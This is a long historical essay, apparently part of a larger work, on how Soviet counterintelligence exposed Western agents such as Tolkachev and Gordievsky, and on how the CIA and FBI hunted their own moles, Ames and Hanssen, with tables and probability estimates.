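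There is much less evidence about Anatoly Filatov, a GRU officer whom the CIA recruited in Algiers and the KGB arrested in 1977. His case was probably one of the two that forced the CIA to send officers home that year. Howard, Ames and Hanssen had not yet begun selling secrets when he was arrested. Koecher could have betrayed him, because Koecher's unit handled recordings from the Soviet mission in Algeria, but there is no evidence that Koecher knew of him. The KGB may have found Filatov by surveillance, though the lack of a known mole is only weak evidence for that.

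### Tolkachev: six years under the watchers' noses

Tolkachev lived about 400 metres from the American embassy. He walked near it for hours looking for diplomats' cars, and from January 1979 he met CIA officers on the street or in his parked car. In 1978 he had posted three innocent-looking letters with secret writing on the back. All three reached the CIA with signs that someone had opened them, presumably a Soviet censor, who had missed the hidden text.

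Security rules at his institute hindered him more than the street surveillance did. At first he took secret documents home under his coat and photographed them during his lunch break. Then the institute's library began to hold readers' building passes until they returned their documents, so he couldn't leave with them. The institute dropped the rule in February 1980 because most of its staff were women who needed to shop at lunchtime. That June he gave the CIA almost 200 rolls of film, more than at any other meeting. Stricter rules later returned, and by November 1983 he had no film to deliver and gave the CIA only 16 pages of notes.

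Soviet security came closest to Tolkachev in April 1983, when officials at his institute urgently asked for a list of everyone who knew about a target-recognition system for a fighter aircraft. He had given the CIA information about that system the month before. He drove to his country house and burned his spying equipment. For several days afterwards, he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him.

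He was not arrested, although his name must have been on the list. One reason may be that he had protected himself against the most obvious check, a look at the library cards that listed the documents each employee had borrowed. His card would have shown far more than his work required, but in March 1981 he had replaced it with a cleaner copy made by the CIA.

Nobody has explained what prompted the inquiry. CIA headquarters noted that it had not sent his report outside the agency until June, so nobody outside could have leaked it. Howard already knew about the case, but the earliest date anyone gives for his contact with the KGB is September 1984, and January 1985 is more likely.

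Tolkachev's meeting with the CIA in January 1985 seemed normal, and his case officer noticed no change in surveillance. In June the KGB was waiting in the bushes at the meeting place. Royden has little doubt that Howard had betrayed Tolkachev, and Ames also gave the KGB his name. The April 1983 inquiry shows that Soviet security might have found Tolkachev without a mole's help. But it had failed to do so in six years, even with a list of suspects, and it caught him within nine months of Howard talking.

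### Why screening alone finds few spies

Tolkachev was one man among many thousands with access to secrets. Suppose that a check on their behaviour flags some of them as suspicious. The chance that a flagged person is really a spy is:

P(spy | flag) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In this formula, p is the proportion of the group who are spies, s is the proportion of spies the check flags, and f is the proportion of innocent people it flags.

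If 20 of 100,000 officials were spies (p = 0.0002), and the check caught half the spies and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 10 spies and about 1,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in 100 would be right.

If a partial tip narrows the search to 50 people, one of whom is a spy, the proportion of spies rises a hundredfold to 0.02. When the same check flags someone, it is then right about half the time. To do as well among all 100,000 officials, the check could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

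Investigators could also repeat the check on everyone it had flagged:

| Illustrative search | People checked | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officials, one check | 100,000 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Second check on those flagged | about 1,010 | 5 | about 10 | about 1 in 3 |
| One check after a partial tip | 50 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | about 1 in 2 |

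The second round removes most of the false alarms, but the two rounds together have now missed 15 of the 20 spies. The second round works this well only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. An innocent official who drinks heavily and quarrels with his wife will probably look suspicious both times.

The real values of s and f for Soviet surveillance are unknown, and a trained agent would try to keep s low. The KGB could investigate far more innocent people than a Western service could, but a team following one of them could not follow anyone else.

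Surveillance works best when it looks for something that innocent people almost never do. In 1973 a CIA transcriber noticed that the Soviet embassy in Tunis kept telephoning the Tunisian planning ministry, with which it had no official business. Tunisian counterintelligence followed the callers and eventually arrested government officials who were working for the Soviets. A secret meeting with a CIA officer in Moscow was just as hard to explain innocently, which is why the KGB put so much effort into following foreigners. But trained officers and their agents gave it few chances to see such a meeting.

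A mole can narrow the search even if he does not know the spy's name. In 1975 Koecher reported hearing from a colleague who had worked in Tehran that the CIA had recruited a Soviet intelligence officer there, a man of about 30 from Central Asia, probably a Kyrgyz. Very few Soviet officers can have fitted that description. The Czechoslovak intelligence chief in New York was wary of the tip because the CIA might have invented the story to test Koecher by seeing whether the KGB acted on it. Investigators could safely begin by watching the few men who matched, since the CIA would not learn from discreet surveillance that anyone had passed on the story.

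### Did surveillance make moles more damaging?

Moles told the KGB whom to watch, and surveillance helped the KGB turn their information into evidence. Surveillance may also have helped moles by forcing the CIA to share more information about its Moscow agents within the agency.

The KGB might follow any case officer on any day, so the CIA briefed several officers on each Moscow case, and whichever one was not being followed could meet the agent. The CIA therefore told Howard who Tolkachev was before Howard had served a day in Moscow, and Howard later betrayed him. Howard had worked abroad for the Peace Corps and the American aid agency, but never for the CIA. Royden says this clean background made him a good candidate for the job, presumably because the KGB would be less likely to follow him.

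Short meetings also moved much of the work to headquarters. Case officers could not settle an agent's problems in a few minutes on the street, so they cabled them to Washington. Specialists there forged Tolkachev's building pass and library card, analysed his handwriting and planned his escape. Other employees searched for antique Russian jewellery to pay him with, and the CIA's director personally ruled on his request for a poison pill. Each of these tasks created records that someone at headquarters could read or steal.

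But headquarters would have kept files on its agents even if the KGB had followed nobody. Martynov and Motorin met the FBI in and around Washington, where the KGB's Moscow watchers could not follow them, and Ames and Hanssen could still name them. Fear of the KGB could also make the CIA more careful about who learned of a case, as with the Moscow operation in 1990 that only five people at headquarters knew about. Surveillance in Moscow probably made little difference to what Ames could betray about most of the agents on his list. It mattered more for Tolkachev, because the CIA could meet him only in Moscow and therefore had to explain his case to Howard.

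## How many agents were lost to moles

Howard and Ames both told the KGB about Tolkachev, and Ames and Hanssen both named Polyakov, Martynov and Motorin. Adding up each traitor's victims would therefore count these four men twice. It is better to count each agent once, under the source that led the KGB to him, even if surveillance later provided the proof.

The table applies this rule to 23 Soviet citizens who worked secretly for Western services between the 1950s and 1991, or who collected secrets that later reached those services. "Mole" includes Howard, although he had left the CIA. "Chance" means the KGB came across the spying while dealing with something else. An agent was "never caught" if he died or left the country before the KGB identified him. The last column grades the evidence for each classification.

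| Agent | Years of secret work | Fate | Likely lead | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Popov, GRU | 1953–59 | Executed | CIA letter posted by mistake | Surveillance or error | Fair |
| Oleg Penkovsky, GRU | 1961–62 | Executed | Watch on Janet Chisholm | Surveillance or error | Fair |
| Dmitri Polyakov, GRU | 1961–80 | Executed | Hanssen, then Ames | Mole | Strong |
| Aleksei Kulak, KGB | 1962–1970s | Died free | None | Never caught | Good |
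| Vasili Mitrokhin, KGB | 1972–84 | Left for Britain in 1992 | None | Never caught | Strong |
| Aleksandr Ogorodnik, diplomat | 1973 or 1974–77 | Suicide on arrest | Possibly Koecher | Unresolved | Weak |
| Anatoly Filatov, GRU | 1970s | Prison | Unknown | Unresolved | Weak |
| Vladimir Piguzov, KGB | 1970s | Executed | Ames | Mole | Good |
| Leonid Poleshchuk, KGB | 1970s and 1980s | Executed | Disputed | Unresolved | Weak |
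| Oleg Gordievsky, KGB | 1974–85 | Escaped | Disputed | Unresolved | Weak |
| Sergei Bokhan, GRU | 1975–85 | Escaped | Disputed | Unresolved | Weak |
| Arkady Shevchenko, diplomat | 1975–78 | Defected | KGB officers' observations in New York | Surveillance or error | Fair |
| Boris Yuzhin, KGB | 1978–82 | Prison | Ames and Hanssen, after an earlier inquiry | Mole | Fair |
| Adolf Tolkachev, engineer | 1979–85 | Executed | Howard, then Ames | Mole | Strong |
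| Viktor Sheymov, KGB | 1979–80 | Escaped | None | Never caught | Good |
| Vladimir Vetrov, KGB | 1981–82 | Executed | Imprisonment for murder | Chance | Fair |
| Sergey Motorin, KGB | Early 1980s | Executed | Ames, then Hanssen | Mole | Strong |
| Valeriy Martynov, KGB | 1982–85 | Executed | Ames, then Hanssen | Mole | Strong |
| Gennadiy Smetanin, GRU | 1983–85 | Executed | Ames | Mole | Good |
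| Vladimir Vasilyev, GRU | 1983–86 | Executed | Ames | Mole | Good |
| Vladimir Potashov, arms control specialist | 1980s | Prison | Ames | Mole | Good |
| Sergey Vorontsov, KGB | 1984–86 | Executed | Ames | Mole | Good |
| Gennady Varenik, KGB | 1985 | Executed | Ames | Mole | Good |

These are agents whose names have become public, not a random sample, so important men and dramatic cases are probably overrepresented.

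Vetrov is the only one the KGB found by chance. He gave French intelligence thousands of documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. In February 1982 he attacked his mistress and killed a man who tried to intervene. A court jailed him for murder, and the KGB learned of his spying while he was in prison, though accounts differ on how.

Sheymov, a KGB communications specialist, escaped with his wife and daughter in 1980 with the CIA's help. Kulak, whom the FBI called Fedora, died in the Soviet Union without being arrested. Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied foreign intelligence files until he retired in 1984. According to *The Ghost of Angleton* (Redmond, 2023), the CIA's SE Division turned him away before the British accepted him. No Western service knew about him while he was copying files, so no mole could have given the KGB his name, and he had no case officer for the KGB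 to follow.

### The totals

The KGB identified or came to suspect 20 of these agents, not counting the three men who were never caught. How many of the 20 came to its attention through moles depends on the standard of proof.

Ten cases meet a strict standard, under which a mole must have named the agent before his arrest and there must be no solid evidence that the KGB already suspected him. The evidence is strongest for Polyakov, Tolkachev, Motorin and Martynov. For the other six, it rests mainly on the dates of their arrests, the work of CIA investigators and Ames's confession. Ames told the court that he had betrayed "virtually all Soviet agents of the CIA and other American and foreign services" he knew of. Court papers in his case also mention a KGB officer in Moscow, almost certainly Vorontsov, who had told the Americans about "spy dust", an invisible substance the KGB used to track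 American officials.

A looser count includes cases in which a mole plausibly supplied the lead but nobody has proved it. Yuzhin is included because the KGB had already investigated him before Ames and Hanssen named him. Ogorodnik, Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk are also included, which brings the total to 15.

| Agents the KGB identified or suspected | Number | Moles, strict rule | Moles, generous rule |
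|---|---|---|---|
| In the wave of losses that began in May 1985 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| In all other cases | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Moles therefore account for between half and three-quarters of the known losses, but almost all of these belong to the wave that began in 1985. None of the other six cases is a well-documented loss to a mole, and only Ogorodnik's counts as one under the generous rule. That count would rise to three if George Blake exposed Popov and Jack Dunlap exposed Penkovsky. Polyakov could also be placed in the earlier group, since Hanssen first named him in 1979, although he was arrested only after Ames named him again.

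The KGB officer Viktor Cherkashin's rule that only another agent exposes an agent fits 1985 and 1986 much better than the three decades before them. Ames betrayed all ten men in the strict cases, so the cases are not independent evidence. If he had never gone to the Soviet embassy, Howard and Hanssen would still have exposed Polyakov, Tolkachev, Motorin and Martynov, but perhaps not the other six. The West lost agents to moles rarely but in very large batches, whereas it seems to have lost one now and then to surveillance and mistakes.

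### Why the official figures differ

Published totals range from about ten to more than a hundred because they count different things. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Soviets had learned of more than 20 operations in 1985 and 1986, but an operation can be a listening device as well as a person. The committee also found that fewer than half of these losses could plausibly be blamed on Howard. That figure is an upper limit based on what he could have known, and he may have betrayed far fewer.

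The CIA's mid-1988 count of 16 exposed agents included only people. Howard could have betrayed at most ten of them. That is compatible with the committee's figures, since ten is less than half of any number above 20.

Estimates of the damage Ames did vary even more. He admitted passing on information about more than a hundred cases, though some of these had ended long before. TIME reported that the CIA had lost three dozen agents and that the Soviets had executed ten of them. Gordievsky (1996), in *The interposition of some invisible agent*, counted about 15 Soviet citizens betrayed by Ames, plus an unknown number of East Europeans. SleuthSayers' *Circle of Treason* (2026), a blog post written after Ames's death, says that the "dozen or more" agents he gave up were executed, but Yuzhin and Potashov went to prison, and Gordievsky and Bokhan escaped.

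The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that Hanssen had exposed dozens of human sources and that the Soviets had executed at least three of them, including Motorin and Martynov. Both men are also among the ten deaths usually linked to Ames, so Hanssen's three bring the combined total to 10 or 11, depending on whether the third man was also one of the ten.

Ames supplied the lead for seven of the ten executed men in the first table. Of the other three, Howard had probably exposed Tolkachev before Ames did, Hanssen had already named Polyakov, and nobody knows who or what led the KGB to Poleshchuk.

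### The three agents of May 1985

Gordievsky received the cable recalling him from London on Friday 17 May 1985, and Bokhan saw his recall cable in Athens on 21 May. That month, Poleshchuk's son in Moscow received a letter from his father about the flat the KGB was using as bait. Ames admitted naming all three men, but said he did so on 13 June.

Leslie Wiser, who ran the Ames investigation for the FBI, flew to London in July 1994 to check the dates with Gordievsky. Gordievsky was sure that Ames had betrayed him, but he confirmed that his recall had come almost four weeks before the June delivery. "The timeline just didn't work," Wiser told Smithsonian Magazine. The FBI began looking for another source. Howard and Hanssen could not explain the discrepancy, because neither had known the identities of all the agents lost that year. The three main explanations are that Ames named the men earlier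 than he said, that another mole betrayed them, or that the KGB found them by itself.

**Ames gave the wrong date.** He had been in touch with the KGB since 16 April and visited the Soviet embassy again on 15 May. Robert Baer's *The Fourth Man* argues that the CIA had another mole. In a review of the book, CIA veteran Joseph Augustyn points out that nobody knows what Ames said at the May meeting, even if he handed over no documents.

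Mid-May is very late, however. Gordievsky received his recall only two days after that meeting. The trap for Poleshchuk required letters in both directions between Moscow and Lagos. If the letter to his son arrived in May, the KGB had probably started planning the trap before Ames's second visit to the embassy.

April fits better. According to a CIA-published review of Ben Macintyre's book about Gordievsky, Ames probably mentioned him at the first contact, perhaps without giving a name. MI6 had shared Gordievsky's reports with the Americans but not his identity. The CIA had asked Ames to identify the British source, and he had done so by March. If he gave the KGB only a description, that would explain why it launched a huge search for the British agent and then questioned Gordievsky without enough evidence to arrest him.

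Ames, who died in January 2026, always denied this, which weakens the explanation. He wrote to Smithsonian Magazine from prison that he was "quite sure" he had named only two or three false volunteers before 13 June. He had a reason to tell the truth, since his plea bargain required him to cooperate in return for a lighter sentence for his wife. But the June date also suited him, because he liked to describe his first approach as a clever swindle that harmed nobody, which would be false if he had betrayed real agents in April. He may also have been mistaken, since he admitted drinking heavily before his meetings with the KGB.

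Milton Bearden, a former senior CIA officer, and John Lewis, who once ran the FBI's national security division, both believe another mole betrayed the agents. Bearden told Smithsonian Magazine there might even have been a fifth traitor, and that old friends in MI6 also suspected one, "either one of ours or theirs". Cherkashin, who handled Ames, has called the existence of a fourth mole "undeniable". He may know, but he may also have said it to worry the Americans.

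A single mole would have needed unusual access. Bokhan and Poleshchuk were CIA agents in different Soviet services on different continents, and Gordievsky worked for the British, who were hiding his identity from the CIA. Ames was one of the very few people who could have known about all three. Two moles could have betrayed the three agents between them, but both would have had to start naming agents at about the same time.

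Augustyn thinks the KGB probably found the three men by ordinary investigation, because its Second Chief Directorate was so capable. But they were living in London, Athens and Lagos, where the directorate's Moscow surveillance teams could not follow them. Smithsonian Magazine says a mistake by the agents or their case officers, or an intercepted message, could also have exposed them, but reports that some experienced American investigators doubt this. An intercepted CIA message could have exposed Bokhan or Poleshchuk, but is less likely to have exposed a British agent.

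The timing would also be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose that ordinary investigation uncovered an agent abroad every two years on average, at random. The chance of uncovering three in any particular month would be about 1 in 86,000, and the chance of this happening in at least one month over 20 years would be about 1 in 360. The chance of uncovering two in the same month over the same period would be about one in five. So if Ames exposed Gordievsky in April, the KGB could plausibly have found Bokhan and Poleshchuk by itself.

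The simplest explanation is that Ames said more in April than he later admitted. He is the only known traitor who was in contact with the KGB at the right time and knew about all three men. But no document shows that he named or described them before June, so the cases remain unresolved.

### The dispute over a fourth man

The search for another mole drew on both the events of May 1985 and a source inside Russian intelligence, Aleksandr Zaporozhsky, whom the CIA called Max. A CIA officer met him in Addis Ababa in 1988. According to The Intercept, he reported that the KGB had one mole in the CIA and another in the FBI, and his information helped identify Ames and Hanssen. He also said there was a CIA mole more senior than Ames.

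In 1994 the CIA set up a Special Investigations Unit to investigate losses that Ames's spying could not explain. Its first chief, Laine Bannerman, worked with two CIA colleagues, Diana Worthen and MaryAnn Hough, and the FBI analyst Jim Milburn. They drew up a matrix comparing clues about the unknown spy with what particular officers had known and done. According to the clues, the spy had attended staff meetings of the CIA's operations directorate and had seen index cards describing meeting places in Moscow.

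Baer writes in his 2022 book that in November 1994 Bannerman presented findings that pointed to Paul Redmond, one of the officers listening to her. Redmond had revived the hunt for Ames in 1991. Nobody has charged him with espionage, and he denies the accusation. He and Edward Curran, the FBI official who supervised espionage investigations at the CIA, both say they don't remember any such briefing. Redmond asks why anyone would have briefed him if he had been the suspect.

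Redmond's strongest defence is that he knew who the CIA's best Russian sources were and they survived. Rita (2023) stresses in *A Response To The Fourth Man by Robert Baer* that he knew every source who was helping the mole hunt. Ames, Hanssen and Philby all tried to remove people who might expose them. If Redmond had been a mole, he would have had a very strong reason to betray Zaporozhsky, yet Zaporozhsky went on reporting for years. A very cautious mole might have held back to avoid suspicion, but it is hard to believe that Moscow would have let the CIA catch Ames and other valuable spies to protect Redmond.

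Zaporozhsky's clues also turned out to fit Hanssen, whom he had wrongly placed in the CIA, according to *Former CIA Counterintelligence Chiefs Weigh in on The Fourth Man* (Sulick, Webb and Kelton, 2023). The evidence identifying Hanssen was obtained in 2000, after Baer's CIA sources had retired. Augustyn adds that nobody Baer interviewed could recall when or where Zaporozhsky had claimed there was another mole. Sulick thought Zaporozhsky was exaggerating to stay relevant.

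Worthen and Milburn, who worked on the case, told The Intercept in 2022 that they still believed in a fourth man, and Milburn said there was more evidence that he could not discuss. Joseph Wippl, in a review quoted by Boston University's *Wippl Reviews Book Exploring Cold War-Era Counterintelligence Investigations*, calls the team's profiles and matrices professional. But the matrices depended on the clues put into them, and if Zaporozhsky was wrong about where the spy worked, even careful analysis of CIA officers could only have produced an innocent suspect.

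Rita, who headed the unit from 2008 to 2014, says that by the mid-2000s it had found solid answers to the clues that did not concern Hanssen and concluded that they did not point to a fourth man. The accusation against Redmond therefore looks very weak. But Rita does not say what the answers were, and Hanssen's spying cannot explain the events of May 1985, because he did not approach the KGB until that October. The public still has no proven explanation of how the KGB came to suspect Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk.

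Both sides rely on secret files that outsiders cannot check, and both have a personal stake in the dispute. Bannerman lost her post in 1995 after a long quarrel with her superiors over sharing information with the FBI. Baer's sources suspected that Redmond had arranged her removal, but Rita, who was working in the unit, blames the quarrel. Most of Redmond's defenders are former colleagues, and some helped run the investigations that Baer criticises.

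### Biases in the record

Retired KGB officers may credit surveillance out of pride or because they are repeating the old cover story, while Cherkashin has reason to credit moles. Ehrman (2005), in *Spy Handler*, a review for the CIA's journal, still found many insights into the KGB in Cherkashin's memoir, some probably unintended. A detail that a retired officer reveals without seeing its importance may be more reliable than his opinion of why his service succeeded.

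CIA veterans have a different incentive to blame moles, because doing so relieves case officers of the fear that their own mistakes killed their agents. According to Time, Polyakov's American handlers agonised over what they might have done wrong until Ames's arrest in 1994. "Joe", who recruited Poleshchuk in Nepal, also blamed himself for years. Once Ames had confessed, officers could attribute almost any loss to him and stop looking for their own errors.

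In the 1980s, however, the CIA was biased against blaming moles. Redmond thinks this was a reaction to James Angleton, the counterintelligence chief whose search for a Soviet spy had damaged innocent officers' careers in the 1960s and 1970s. The senior officials in charge when the losses began had seen that happen, and Redmond believes they were reluctant to suspect a colleague. The same official could therefore have been too slow to blame a mole in 1986 and too quick ten years later.

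The surviving evidence is also skewed towards moles. Long public inquiries followed the arrests of Ames and Hanssen, but most comparable records of what Soviet surveillance found are still in closed archives. If the KGB stopped a scientist on his way to approach an American diplomat, the CIA might never have learned that he existed, and he would be missing from every Western list of lost agents. Even ten such arrests would cut the moles' share under the strict rule from half to a third.

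The number of agents who were never caught is also unknown. Intelligence services have good reason to keep their names secret, especially if the agents or their families still live in Russia. Learning of more such agents would reduce the proportion of all agents whom the KGB caught, whether through moles or surveillance, but would not change the proportion of captured agents whom moles exposed.

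## How Western services found the KGB's moles

Western services also had to find moles among their own officials, but they could not watch thousands of people, read everyone's mail or forbid foreign travel, and they usually had to prove a case in a criminal court. If they still caught the KGB's moles mainly through sources inside Soviet bloc services, then catching spies by penetrating the other side's services is not peculiar to closed states.

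### Sources who exposed moles

Information from a Polish intelligence officer, Michael Goleniewski, led MI6 to George Blake, one of its own officers, who had spied for the KGB since his captivity in the Korean War. In anonymous letters to the CIA from 1958 onwards, Goleniewski reported that the KGB had obtained MI6 documents. MI6 at first blamed a burglary at its Brussels office. After Goleniewski defected in January 1961, MI6 re-examined who had handled the documents and settled on Blake. It called him back from Lebanon, where he was studying Arabic, on the pretext of discussing his next job. MI6 had little evidence it could use in court until Blake confessed under questioning that April. A judge sentenced him to 42 years in prison.

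Michael Bettaney worked against Soviet espionage at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In 1983 he put secret papers through the letterbox of Arkady Guk, the head of the KGB's London station, and offered more. Guk suspected a British trick and did not reply. Oleg Gordievsky, who worked under Guk, told MI6 about the offer, and MI5 investigated its staff and identified Bettaney. Gordievsky also had his own safety to consider, because an MI5 officer in regular contact with the KGB might have exposed him.

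Vitaly Yurchenko's defection in August 1985 exposed Edward Lee Howard and a former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The former NSA employee had sold the agency's secrets at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980. The FBI had recorded his telephone call to the embassy when he first approached the Soviets, but for more than five years it could not identify him because it did not know whose voice to compare with the recording. In 1985 NSA employees listened to the tape and recognised a former colleague, Ronald Pelton.

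Yurchenko did not expose Aldrich Ames, who questioned him 20 times that summer and was sometimes alone with him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found nothing to indicate that Yurchenko knew Ames was a mole.

The clearest exception to the pattern is John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold codes to the KGB from the late 1960s. For about 17 years, neither a KGB source nor a security check pointed to him. His former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The office that took her statement initially filed it away, but the bureau later tapped Walker's telephone, followed him to a dead drop in Maryland in May 1985 and arrested him.

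Accounts differ on how Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in November 1996, was found. The FBI's public account began with polygraph tests that he failed in late 1995. But The Intercept (2022) reports that Aleksandr Zaporozhsky, the CIA's source in Russian intelligence, gave the agency a lead in 1996. He reportedly said that Moscow had recruited an officer in Kuala Lumpur who was now at the CIA's training centre in Virginia, a description that fitted very few people.

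| Mole | Employer | First useful lead | From inside the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Blake | MI6 | Goleniewski | Yes |
| Michael Bettaney | MI5 | Gordievsky | Yes |
| Edward Lee Howard | CIA, until 1983 | Yurchenko | Yes |
| Ronald Pelton | NSA, until 1979 | Yurchenko | Yes |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | KGB file bought from a former Russian officer | Yes |
| Harold Nicholson | CIA | Polygraph tests or Zaporozhsky | Disputed |
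| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Colleague's report of his spending | Disputed |
| John Walker | US Navy | Former wife | No |

Sources on the other side exposed five, and perhaps seven, of these eight men. The list covers only well-known cases. The proportion might be different among all Americans who spied, many of whom never worked for an intelligence service.

In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General calls recruiting people in hostile services "the most valuable tool for identifying moles". But a service cannot recruit such sources whenever it needs them. Goleniewski and Yurchenko volunteered, as Ames and Hanssen did for the KGB. In May 1987 the CIA and FBI agreed to search worldwide for Soviet officers who might know what had caused the losses of 1985 and 1986, and expected to pay a high price. The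 programme ran until Ames's arrest in 1994 and had "relatively marginal results", according to the Senate committee.

### How the CIA found Ames

In September 1986 Jeanne Vertefeuille, a CIA officer serving abroad, received a cryptic cable from her boss in counterintelligence, according to the agency's *Ames Mole Hunt Team*. She came home to lead the four-person task force on the losses, which included two retired specialists. Senior managers wanted people who understood operations and did not ask for anyone trained in investigation or finance. They also thought a small team was less likely to alert a mole.

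The search nearly stopped in 1988, when the team's members had to help set up a new Counterintelligence Center. One investigator handled the inquiries into individuals. He spent about a year on an SE Division employee who had trouble with polygraph tests and lived far beyond a CIA salary, before learning that the employee's spouse had inherited money. He also followed up a vague report that the KGB had penetrated a particular CIA office. After reviewing 90 people he had ten suspects, but there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

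In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames had suddenly become rich. The colleague knew that Ames had been short of money before his posting to Rome, that his wife's family was not wealthy, and that he had known about the lost cases. The investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no sign of a mortgage. Treasury records showed three large cash transactions since 1985.

The inquiry then stalled. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. After the course, his superiors sent him to Europe to follow other leads. In August a defector said that the KGB had recruited an SE Division officer in the mid-1970s, and the team spent more than a year on this claim before judging it unreliable.

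Two CIA officers and two FBI employees began a joint inquiry in the summer of 1991. They identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention, based partly on what one participant called "vibes". Ames was on everyone's list, though some team members suspected others more. That October they lost more time on a story about a Soviet-born mole, which a CIA officer abroad had probably invented to advance his career or make money.

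The team returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992. His credit card bills were as high as $30,000 a month. Sandy Grimes was compiling a computer chronology of his work and his reported contacts with Soviet officials. In August, her colleague Dan Payne read out newly arrived bank records while she typed them in. Grimes told the National Security Archive that Ames had reported a lunch with the Soviet diplomat Sergey Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985, and that the bank records showed a deposit the next day. She found three such matches, according to WRVO's *Remembering Sandra Grimes, mole hunter* (2025). She conceded that they "don't make a conviction", but she was sure that Ames was the spy.

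Three matches would be unlikely to occur by chance. If Ames had 14 lunches with Chuvakhin in about 300 working days, a cash deposit on a random working day would have about a 5 percent chance of coming the day after a lunch. If he made only three large deposits, the chance of all three coming the day after a lunch would be about 1 in 10,000. Even if the team had made the same comparison for all 198 employees, and each had lunched with a Soviet diplomat as often, it would have had only about a 1 in 50 chance of finding an innocent person with three matches. Such matches are therefore better evidence of spying than heavy drinking or debt, which are common among innocent people.

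The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) that all of these records existed by 1988 and that only about 40 CIA employees had access to nearly all the lost cases. Investigators could have compared those employees' bank accounts with their contacts years earlier, but nobody asked for Ames's records until the summer of 1992. The CIA had kept its suspicions about his money from the FBI until 1991, and the FBI had not pressed for a joint inquiry.

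### The Russian source in the Ames case

In October 1994 officials gave a different account of how the FBI had caught Ames, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*. They said that a former Communist intelligence officer had described the mole to the FBI in the spring of 1993. The description did not name him, but it was so specific that Ames "became the focus in a matter of days". The FBI used it to get permission to examine his records secretly and then to tap his telephone.

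Leslie Wiser, who ran the case for the FBI, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that "the first big break" had been the 1992 match between deposits and meetings. The dates support him, since the joint team was already fairly certain about Ames that October, some six months before the source's description arrived. But the team's final report, in March 1993, only listed him among about 40 people. FBI employees later told the Justice Department's Inspector General that the bank evidence alone would have justified an investigation. The Russian source probably speeded up a case that Grimes and her colleagues had largely made.

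The CIA and the FBI both had an interest in the answer, because in 1994 the White House and Congress gave the FBI more authority over espionage cases at the CIA. The FBI became certain of Ames's guilt in September 1993, when agents searching his rubbish found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. They arrested him in February 1994, just before he was due to make an official trip to Moscow, because they did not dare let him go.

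### What the internal checks missed

The CIA gave its employees regular polygraph tests, which record bodily reactions such as changes in breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. Ames took one on 2 May 1986, after a year of spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried about an approach in Rome, and the examiner passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in June 1993 also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets, though by then they knew he was the main suspect.

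In April 1991 Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hiding contacts with foreigners. Four days later he took the test again with another examiner and passed. Neither examiner had seen the new background investigation, in which a colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The first examiner noted that he was not wholly convinced of Ames's innocence "because of the money situation". The result still made the mole hunters less suspicious of Ames, so testing him was worse than not testing him at all. The KGB had advised him only to relax. Ames said he might never have begun spying if he had known he would be tested within a year, so polygraphs may deter some people even when they fail to detect others.

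Ames's spending was much better evidence. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, about four times his take-home pay of $336,164. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very little information, that the family was prominent and had donated land worth millions of dollars. The team put the Ames inquiry on hold that autumn. Ames had prepared a notarised letter describing his house as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him how he had paid for it.

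The FBI's check on itself was even weaker. Its task force on the betrayal of Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin could not establish who had seen the files, but found that as many as 250 employees in the Washington field office alone had probably known about the two cases. It did not investigate any of them. In its September 1987 report, the task force said it had found no evidence of a spy in the FBI, but did not mention that it had hardly looked for one.

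Hanssen never took a polygraph test in 25 years at the bureau. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random tests, but their superiors refused, largely for fear of casting suspicion on innocent people. That fear was reasonable with thousands of loyal employees to test, but ignoring a specific report was harder to justify. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He told a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed his concerns.

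### The hunt for Hanssen

Ames's arrest did not explain all the losses, so the FBI began searching for another mole and decided early on that he worked for the CIA. By the late 1990s its main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had spent much of his career studying Soviet illegals. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2003) considered the initial choice of Kelley understandable, given what the FBI knew at the time, but faulted the bureau for continuing to pursue him after years of investigation had produced no conclusive evidence.

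FBI agents secretly searched Kelley's home, and he passed a polygraph test. In 1998 they sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI. The CIA put him on leave in 1999, and agents questioned his relatives. The squad believed it had chosen him by an objective, scientific process, so it read his ambiguous behaviour as further evidence of guilt. Some senior managers had serious doubts, but they let the squad send the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated Kelley as a mole and ask whether prosecutors could charge him.

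The FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own employees, but it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of them during the search. The hunt for Kelley also helped prompt the real mole, Hanssen, to return to spying. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found documents about the hunt in the bureau's computer system and learned Kelley's name within a day. He later told investigators that he had decided to "save" the suspect by warning the Russians. He also needed money, and he contacted them again that July.

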